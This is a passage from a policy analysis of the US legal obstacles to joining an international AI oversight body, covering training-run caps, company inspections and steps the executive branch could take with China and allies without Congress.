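| Funding ban over Palestinian membership | Congress | Only if the agency belongs to the UN system |
| No power to cap private training runs | Congress | Yes |
| No power to force inspections on companies | Congress, which would have to provide for warrants | Yes |

The obstacles that only Congress can remove mostly concern American companies and American money, so the president would need votes in Congress whether or not China joined. Leaving China out would make those votes easier to win.

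A president could still begin at once. The executive branch can exchange incident reports with Beijing, test open-weight models alongside Chinese scientists, work on monitoring equipment with a published design, and accept inspections at companies that agree to them. It could do the same with allies. For compulsory measures, the president would do better to send Congress a bill on inspections and training limits before the charter was finished. The bill would be useful with or without China, and other founders could see what the United States was able to promise before they made concessions in return.
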